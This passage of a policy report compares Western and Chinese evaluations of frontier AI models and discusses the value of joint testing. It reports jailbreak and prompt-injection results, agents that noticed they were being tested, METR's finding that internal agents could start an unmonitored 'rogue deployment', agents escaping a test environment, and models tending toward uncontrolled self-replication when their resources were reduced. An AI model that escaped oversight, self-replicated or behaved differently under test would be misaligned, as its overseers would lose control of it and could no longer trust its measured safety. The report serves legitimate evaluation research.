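The method assumes that one general ability explains performance on every task, so it fits poorly when a model is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI had good answers to the suspicion that it had picked tests to make the model look weak. It had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one of them to rule out errors in its set-up. But it estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

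CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the unevenness more clearly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 | No score |
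| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |

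The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on exam questions, which have become too easy to separate strong models. They score roughly half as high on hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, a marked change from the DeepSeek results nine months earlier.

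For these safeguard figures, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers with no added filters and compared them with American models that had their developers' filters switched on. The figures fairly represent what a criminal gets by downloading the model, but they are weak evidence about Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test and which may block more.

### How well the Western results agree

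The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Testers gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

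A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI therefore estimated that the best open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

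AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks. The simulation has no defenders, and when a model stalls, the testers cannot tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The lag doesn't predict how soon an open model will repeat the jump AISI saw in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

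DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind according to CAISI and about five months behind on AISI's short tasks. Both estimates can be right, since CAISI averaged over five fields and AISI measured one. On GLM-5.2's hacking ability, where the two institutes measured much the same thing, both found Opus 4.6 to be the nearest equivalent. This agreement is encouraging, but CAISI runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework from AISI, so both results could contain the same errors.

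UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32 percent. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

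Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI published their results between those dates, and the way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. But the episode shows how much Western testers depend on a Chinese company's decision to publish, and that they can run fewer tests when the company withholds the weights for even a few days.

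The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but it arose between close allies using the same benchmark on the same model. This suggests that much more could go wrong in a comparison between institutions that have never worked together.

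METR has also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement. Several Western organizations can therefore already measure dangerous abilities in published models, and a Chinese partner would add little to the basic scores.

### Chinese tests of American models

Concordia AI runs the nearest Chinese counterpart to this work, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia built the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lack a common standard and independent checks, and one-off outside tests don't show change over time.

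The platform gives each model a Capability Score, from benchmarks of what it could do in a dangerous field, and a Safety Score, from benchmarks such as how often it refuses harmful requests. It also reports a Risk Index for each danger. Concordia pays particular attention to a list of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, and model B scores 70 and 60. A is more capable and less safe than B, so B is left off the list. Model C, with 60 and 20, is included because A and B are both safer. Most of the models on Concordia's list were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were much more capable than other models and about equally safe.

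The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index had risen over the past year by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk. Risk rose and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax in hacking, biology and chemistry, and rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On an honesty benchmark, which Concordia treats as an early warning for loss of control, only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent of the models tested scored below 50.

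Concordia, a Beijing organization, ranked two American model families as the safest. CAISI had reached a similar result about jailbreaks using different tests, but it answered to political leaders who wanted that result. Concordia had no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its finding makes CAISI's more believable.

The two also differ on some points. Concordia found open-weight and closed models about equally capable and safe outside biology, while CAISI stresses how far the Chinese open models trail. Much of this difference arises because Concordia looked across the whole field and CAISI looked at the leaders. Their disagreement over Cybench is harder to explain. Concordia gave 40 as the highest score any model had reached, but CAISI's December 2025 table gives GPT-5, which Concordia's report also covered, a score of 73.5 on a benchmark of the same name.

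Concordia may have left GPT-5 out of that test or used fewer exercises. It may have given the models less time or poorer tools, in which case it underestimated how dangerous they were. GPT-5 may also have refused some tasks. An evaluator who can use a closed model only as customers do measures the model and its filters together, so a low score can mean that the model couldn't do the task or that something stopped it. CAISI avoided this problem in its 2026 tests by running American models with the developers' system-level filters switched off.

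Concordia AI's later reports are more worrying. It wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control, in which models might deceive or escape the people in charge of them, had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from the new version, since changing a scoring system can change the scores even when the models stay the same.

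Shanghai AI Lab also tests frontier models, and published an updated risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. The lab uses two thresholds, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. In an earlier round of testing, which covered seven dangers including self-replication and collusion between models, no recent frontier model crossed a red line. Converting that result into CAISI's points or AISI's months would require knowing exactly where the lab draws its lines and how much effort it put into drawing out the models' capabilities.

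### What neither side can see from outside

Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a model that Chinese evaluators cannot test on their own, since Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its system-level filters off and found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks on Chrome's engine, and AISI has also tested the model. A Chinese evaluator cannot check their findings and has to trust two foreign governments, while an American who doubts a Chinese result on GLM-5.2 can download the model and test it.

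Anthropic had reasons to refuse. A rival could use the model to find ways into widely used software, and could use its answers to help train a competing model. The decision is also no longer Anthropic's alone, because an American export order limits Mythos 5 to approved users. But it is unclear how Anthropic would respond to a narrower request, such as having its own staff run a Chinese laboratory's questions and return only the scores.

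Some of the most important models never reach customers. METR's main conclusion from its work inside four American companies in early 2026 was that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). No test of a released model could have supported that conclusion, because it depends on what the companies' monitoring would have caught. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has published a comparable study of them, so an American official has no independent way to judge whether agents inside DeepSeek or Alibaba could do the same.

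Training records are also unavailable, even when the weights are public. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on those CAISI had kept private. Some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data, or DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests on which the model did well. Auditors could settle this by checking the training data, which would also help settle the American accusation that Chinese firms distilled American models.

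Outside testers also can't learn from a model's weights what its developer knew. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. It may have run no such tests, or it may have run them, found what CAISI found and released the model anyway. Those would be different failures, and outsiders would need internal documents or interviews to tell which happened. Similarly, testing OpenAI's public models would not reveal how its agents got out of their test environment in July, or how long the company took to notice.

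Companies in both countries can keep outsiders from learning these things by saying nothing. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine developers for its summer 2026 safety index, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond. Their silence may help explain why three of the four received failing grades.

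### Which benefits of collaboration remain

The objection that each side can test alone is right about the basic task of measuring what a published model can do. CAISI and AISI measured GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, and it would not have been worth waiting for an agreement with a Chinese organization. The objection is only partly right about Chinese evaluators, who can study American closed models in the form customers get, if export orders and the providers' terms of service allow it.

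The weakness of testing alone is that an evaluator may not know when its test is wrong. The gap between 40 and 73.5 on Cybench could reflect a trivial difference in set-up or a serious underestimate of a dangerous ability, and two teams comparing their settings and logs could probably find out which in days. Developers can also help. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower until it used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and CAISI had to infer from public listings which version of the model Z.ai gives its own customers. If a developer hasn't published such a prompt, a foreign tester may never learn that its score is too low.

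The largest benefits depend on access to what companies keep private, which evaluators cannot grant each other. Concordia AI cannot give METR access to DeepSeek's training records, and METR cannot give Concordia access to Mythos. An agreement between them would help with this only if it led developers or governments to admit someone they now exclude, and so far the most prominent request of that kind has been refused.

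The objection could also weaken over time, because it depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their strongest models. Concordia reported in its September 2026 newsletter that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October it said it did not think new Chinese export controls on AI meant the end of open-weight releases. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, American and British evaluators would have to ask for access that they now take for granted, as Chinese evaluators do with Mythos.

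## What joint testing would add to AI auditing

Joint testing, in which two or more bodies run an agreed evaluation and compare results, can expose faults that an evaluator working alone would miss. If two teams get different scores on the same test, they know to look for the cause. Supporters also hope it would extend testing to more languages, let countries compare their danger thresholds, add test questions, and spread early warnings about new kinds of failure.

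A group of governments that does not include China has tried joint testing three times, and its reports give some support to several of these hopes.

### The international network's three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are the European Union's AI Office and institutes from the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, South Korea and Kenya.

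| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | The US, Britain and Singapore ran the tests; other members gave advice | Singapore and Japan led the language tests and Britain the hacking tests, with Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU; the US commented on the hacking analysis | Singapore led the tests of fraud and data leaks and Britain the hacking tests, with the same other members except the US |
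| Models | Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language tests, both open-weight | Two unnamed agents, one closed and one open-weight, for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages on one benchmark | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu |
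| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | Requests involving privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus hacking benchmarks | Tasks in which agents could commit fraud or leak private data, plus hacking exercises |

No Chinese institution took part in any of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role and reports that the network had published no further exercise by October 2026. The paper's records would not show unpublished tests or tests that China had joined outside the network.

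The members cared more about learning how to test than about the scores. The report on the second exercise names its two models but doesn't show which model got which score, and the report on the third doesn't name its models at all. Anonymity probably makes it easier for governments to take part, and might do the same for China. But an auditor can't use an anonymous score to check a developer's claims about its model.

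### Finding out why two scores differ

The pilot gives the clearest evidence that testing teams benefit from comparing their work. Teams from the three institutes tested Llama-3.1 on the same school mathematics problems, showing it eight solved examples before each one. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American team scored 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to their limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

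On the reading test, the American team recorded a score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The Americans had spent longer improving their prompt and had asked the model to reason before it answered, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Debugging would not close this gap, because no team had made a mistake and each had measured what the model does with a different amount of help. They decided that reporting the range of scores across approaches was more informative.

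Either explanation could account for the gap between Concordia AI's and CAISI's best scores on Cybench. The pilot teams found their answers by meeting every week and sharing their code. Rivals may be reluctant to share code that contains their best elicitation methods.

Supporters of work with China expect an extra benefit from a second team with different incentives. People tend to look hardest for mistakes in results they dislike. If an American agency finds that a Chinese model is unsafe, few people in the agency have a reason to suspect the test, while a Chinese team would have a strong reason to look for flaws in it. The reverse holds when a Chinese laboratory reports that a Chinese model is safe. The argument is plausible, but the network's exercises don't test it, because the pilot teams came from friendly governments and none had an obvious interest in a bad result for Llama.

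The benefit also depends on the second team running the model itself. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the main tests, and that there are no documented model runs by Canada or Kenya in any of the three exercises. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. A team that only translates prompts and grades answers may catch a bad translation, but is unlikely to catch a fault in the set-up that produced the answers.

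A Chinese institute that joined on the terms Kenya had would therefore add language skills but hardly any independent checking. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. These changes would also partly meet Cai Cuihong's objection to risk frameworks that the United States has defined alone.

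### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An American team, A, and a Chinese team, B, send the same 300 harmful prompts to one open-weight model. Each team's graders then decide which of the answers that team received are harmful.

| | B records harm | B records no harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A records harm | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| A records no harm | 36 | 210 | 246 |
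| Total | 81 | 219 | 300 |

Team A reports a harm rate of 18 percent (54 in 300), and Team B reports 27 percent (81 in 300). A newspaper could truthfully write that the Chinese team found the model 50 percent more dangerous than the American team did.

The teams reached the same verdict on 45 + 210 = 255 prompts, so their raw agreement is 85 percent. Both teams call most answers harmless, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the teams achieved. If A called a random 18 percent of answers harmful and B a random 27 percent, both would say "harmful" about 5 percent of the time (0.18 × 0.27) and "harmless" about 60 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.73), so they would agree on about 65 percent of prompts by chance. Their actual agreement is 20 points higher, out of a possible 35, which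 gives a kappa of about 0.57.

McNemar's test checks whether one team tended to find harm more often than the other, using only the 45 prompts on which they differed. If neither did, each team would be the one recording harm on about half of those prompts. Instead, A alone recorded harm on 9 and B alone on 36. The statistic is (36 − 9)² ÷ (36 + 9) = 16.2. By chance, it would exceed 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time and reach 16.2 less than once in 10,000 tests, so the two teams are almost certainly doing something different.

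Neither figure shows why the results differ. The model may have given team B worse answers, or B's graders may be stricter. To find out, team A sends its transcripts to B's graders, who find harm in 25 percent of them. A's own graders had found harm in 18 percent of the same transcripts, so 7 of the 9 points come from grading. The other 2 points come from the answers, perhaps because B used different settings or the model varies from one run to the next. This split is approximate, and A's graders should also score B's transcripts, since that might give a different split.

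The teams would then read the answers on which the graders disagreed. They might find that A accepts any answer that opens with a warning, while B checks what comes after it. They could agree on one rule and regrade everything within days, without having to show each other any method for making the model more capable.

### What graders disagreed about in practice

The network's graders ran into this problem in the second exercise, where people and an automated judge (another AI model) graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with the people on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the tested model gave a warning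 and then supplied the harmful content anyway, and the judge accepted the warning.

One user, for example, had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

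Grading mattered less in another comparison. When an answer in English and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers differed in content more than 80 percent of the time, whereas grading explains most of the gap in the invented example. But the network's graders all worked from a guide that Singapore had written. American and Chinese teams that each started with their own guide would probably disagree more about grading.

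The third exercise was harder to grade because the graders had to judge actions as well as words. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the larger agent behaved acceptably in 46 percent of tasks and the smaller one in 23 percent. Two automated judges disagreed with the human graders on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human graders counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the automated judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

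These pass rates also don't separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and on some tasks it failed if it couldn't operate its tools. On harmless tasks that carried a risk of leaking private data, the smaller agent passed 48 percent of the time in Mandarin and 12 percent in English, mainly because it kept failing to complete its tool use in English. The percentages alone could wrongly suggest that its safeguards were four times better in Mandarin.

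### Tests in Chinese and other languages

The network tested in Chinese without China's participation. Australia supplied the Mandarin graders and Canada the Cantonese ones. In the third exercise, the larger agent resisted planted instructions to leak private data in 84 percent of the English tasks but only 56 percent of the Mandarin ones. Such a weakness would matter as much to a Western company with Chinese-speaking customers as to a regulator in Beijing.

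A partner in China would be more useful for its knowledge of local law and customs. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, became pointless because the Canadian copyright expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

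One of Kenya's tasks in the third exercise drew on local knowledge to test a type of fraud that testers elsewhere could easily have missed. It told the agent to pose as customer service staff from Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a link for changing the PIN of a mobile-money account. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. A Chinese institute could write similar tasks about payment services and frauds common in China, and foreign evaluators could then try them on their own models.

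A good result in a less common language may not last. Both agents seemed to resist planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were simply worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Chinese and Western teams may disagree about what counts as harmful, particularly in political speech. They would get more useful comparisons from tests involving fraud or malicious hacking, which are already crimes in both China and Western countries.

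### Comparable danger thresholds

Outsiders can't easily convert Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines into CAISI's scores. If both institutions tested the same few published models, they could see which of CAISI's scores correspond to the yellow line, and each would keep its own scale.

The pilot shows why this has to come before any agreement on a threshold. Suppose the reading test had measured a dangerous skill, and governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80. The American team's 82.7 would have triggered the restriction, but the scores from Singapore and Britain would not have, though all three teams tested the same model. A limit of 20 percent harmful answers would cause the same problem in the invented example, since the model passes when team A tests it and fails when team B does. A threshold means little unless the parties also agree on the prompts, the grading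 rules and how much effort testers put into elicitation.

None of the network's exercises tried to set a common threshold, so this benefit is a reasonable expectation that hasn't been tested. Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification. They say such work helped arms control agreements to progress. But agreeing on a measurement doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

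### Pooled questions and the rule of three

Evaluators need more test questions than they have. Seah and colleagues found few public tests suited to agents, so they adapted tasks from seven existing collections and added the ten from Kenya. One of the seven, Agent-SafetyBench, comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and supplied 31 tasks. The hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the United States took no part in the third exercise. Evaluators can therefore already use published questions from other countries without any agreement between institutes. A formal partnership would help mainly if the partners shared private questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

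More prompts also allow stronger conclusions when a model passes every one. Suppose a team sends a model 300 independent prompts and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, the chance of getting 300 harmless answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent trials. With 600 independent prompts and no failures, the bound falls to about 0.5 percent.

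Two teams can't claim the lower figure if they both send the same 300 prompts, because their 600 answers would cover only 300 different requests. If the list leaves out a request that the model mishandles, sending the list twice won't reveal the failure. The bound is also too optimistic if the 300 prompts are small variations on ten ideas. And it covers only requests like the ones in the test, whereas a criminal will keep looking for one that works.

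Repeating a test also shows how reliably a model does something. In the third exercise's hacking tests, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other did so in 39. A team that tried each task only once would often have reported that a model couldn't do something it could do on another attempt.

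Joint testers have to divide their effort between identical prompts, which let them compare their methods, and new prompts, which help them learn more about the model. For example, two teams could share 100 prompts and each write 250 of its own. Each team would run 350 prompts, and together they would cover 600.

### Warnings about new failures

A strange result in one laboratory may come from a quirk of one model or prompt, but it is stronger evidence of a general problem when other teams find it elsewhere. In the second exercise, graders working separately found models that gave a warning and then partly complied in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the same happened in English. This gave Vij and colleagues good reason to tell developers about a general weakness and to tell evaluators that automated judges often miss it.

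Some agents also noticed they were in a test. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, the graders found at least two such cases of awareness in the larger agent and five in the smaller one. Unrealistic tools explained many of them but not all. An evaluator elsewhere who reads this can search old transcripts for the same remarks without the original prompts or the model's name.

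The network was slow to share these findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the second exercise to 10 February 2025, and the detailed evaluation report came out in June. A developer can release a new model in that time. If American and Chinese evaluators wanted to warn each other about urgent failures, they would need a way to send a short description within days and the full study later.

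### Shared mistakes and the rest of the company

Teams that agree may have made the same mistake. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and that error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Several teams could have run this task and agreed on a score that was too low. The analysts found the error by reading transcripts. They also searched for signs of technical faults in the test environment and found them in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's.

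Collaboration doesn't prevent ordinary slips in reporting. The detailed results of the hacking tests show that a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance and barely affected Model F's. The summary of the same tests reverses the two models. National teams also give the larger agent's overall pass rate in English as 57.1, 59.5 and 60 percent in different parts of the report, perhaps because they treated ungradable answers differently.

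A Chinese team with its own software and prompts would probably share fewer of these faults than another member of the network. To get that advantage, the teams would have to work separately first and align their methods afterwards. The pilot exposed Singapore's low score because the teams had handled answer length and parsing differently. If they had all adopted Singapore's settings at the start, all three might have reported about 90 percent and been satisfied. Separate teams could still miss the same problem, particularly if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved well both times.

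American and Chinese teams could agree on every answer that GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5 gives and still know little about Z.ai or OpenAI as companies. Most of an audit would remain undone, and treating agreement about one model as a verdict on its developer would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor would still need access to the company, and could then use a test that evaluators in both countries had already tried to break.

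## Whether suitable partners exist on both sides

An evaluator choosing a foreign partner needs to know whether the partner's staff can test advanced models well, whether it can publish results that its government, its funders or the tested company dislike, whether developers show it what they keep private, and whether anyone will act on its findings. Two teams comparing scores on a published model mainly need technical skill, but a joint audit of a company would require all four conditions, and no organization in either country clearly meets them all.

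### CnAISDA, China's representative abroad

The idea for CnAISDA dates from late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park. China took part in the summit, and some of its leading AI experts began to want an institute of their own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe what followed. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The government avoided choosing one group by backing a network. CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

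Its members are institutions that already existed, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the same ministry but has had little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development among members who care more about safety.

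Tsinghua provides the address, phone number and many of the best-known people. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, both work there and have publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI. The main spokesperson is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua research centre.

The British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The same three researchers reported little change that October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its website was only in English. By then, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA.

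CnAISDA has mostly held events and issued statements. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. It has also called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, which is close to what Western evaluators want. But it has no testers to measure whether a model has crossed one. A foreign evaluator could use CnAISDA to find the right Chinese institution and show that the contact has official approval. One of its members or an outside organization would have to do the testing.

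### Chinese organizations that test models

Among Chinese organizations, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have done the work most similar to that of Western evaluators. In July 2025 they published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a process for monitoring and managing severe risks, along with an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. The analysis used the lab's yellow and red lines to sort models into three zones. Developers can keep using green-zone models with routine monitoring, but should add safeguards to yellow-zone models and suspend development or release of red-zone models.

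No model reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks. These results resemble Western findings from the same period, in which models caused concern in some fields but crossed few thresholds. The lab used Inspect, the British testing software, so a Western engineer would find much of its set-up familiar.

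A separate Shanghai AI Lab study tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the study's two scenarios. In one, a system comes under sudden heavy load, and a model might replicate to monitor it better. In the other, someone reduces the resources the model runs on. The researchers recorded whether the model decided that it needed to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had served its purpose. Over half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This need not conflict with the earlier analysis, since a model can show that tendency in a staged emergency without reaching the level the lab defines as a red line.

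The lab's independence is weaker. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which the American think tank IAPS published before CnAISDA existed, describes Shanghai AI Lab as a government-backed institution that mainly aims to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. The lab also develops its own models, so it may be evaluating competitors' models or its own. IAPS still recommended it as a partner for technical research, citing tests the lab had built for dangerous weapons knowledge and manipulation.

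Concordia AI has far fewer ties to model development. It names companies in its rankings, and its risk monitoring has put American models ahead of Chinese ones on safety. It has also published figures showing how little Chinese developers disclose. This is the best evidence that a Beijing organization can publicly criticize Chinese companies, though criticizing the government would be a harder test. Concordia's weakness is its limited access, since its published monitoring relies on models already on the market and no developer has to answer its questions.

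Concordia also has the most experience of working with foreigners. It has joined the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and civil society organizations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, on its steering committee, alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The committee members took part as individuals, and writing a report together takes less trust than running a test, but a joint team could start with people who already know each other.

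CAICT has closer ties to companies and government. It plays a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a large group of Chinese companies, and has run regular safety tests since April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, explains that companies register their models for testing and CAICT then issues certificates and announces results. In July 2025, CAICT published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now known as Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

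CAICT is therefore willing to report that Chinese models are unsafe, but it usually doesn't say which ones. For example, it has reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack. Without the name, foreign evaluators can't repeat the test and customers can't avoid the model. The international network of AI institutes created the same problem by withholding model names in its third joint exercise, so the practice isn't unique to China.

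CAICT's view of safety is also wider than that of most American evaluators. Its tests cover "public order and morality" as well as bias and violent content. When it tested DeepSeek R1 with the Chinese company Ant Group, it reported that 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT considers losing control of a highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near future. The same issue reports that CAICT found most coding models lack sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. American evaluators would probably have more to discuss with CAICT about hacking than about loss of control or political speech.

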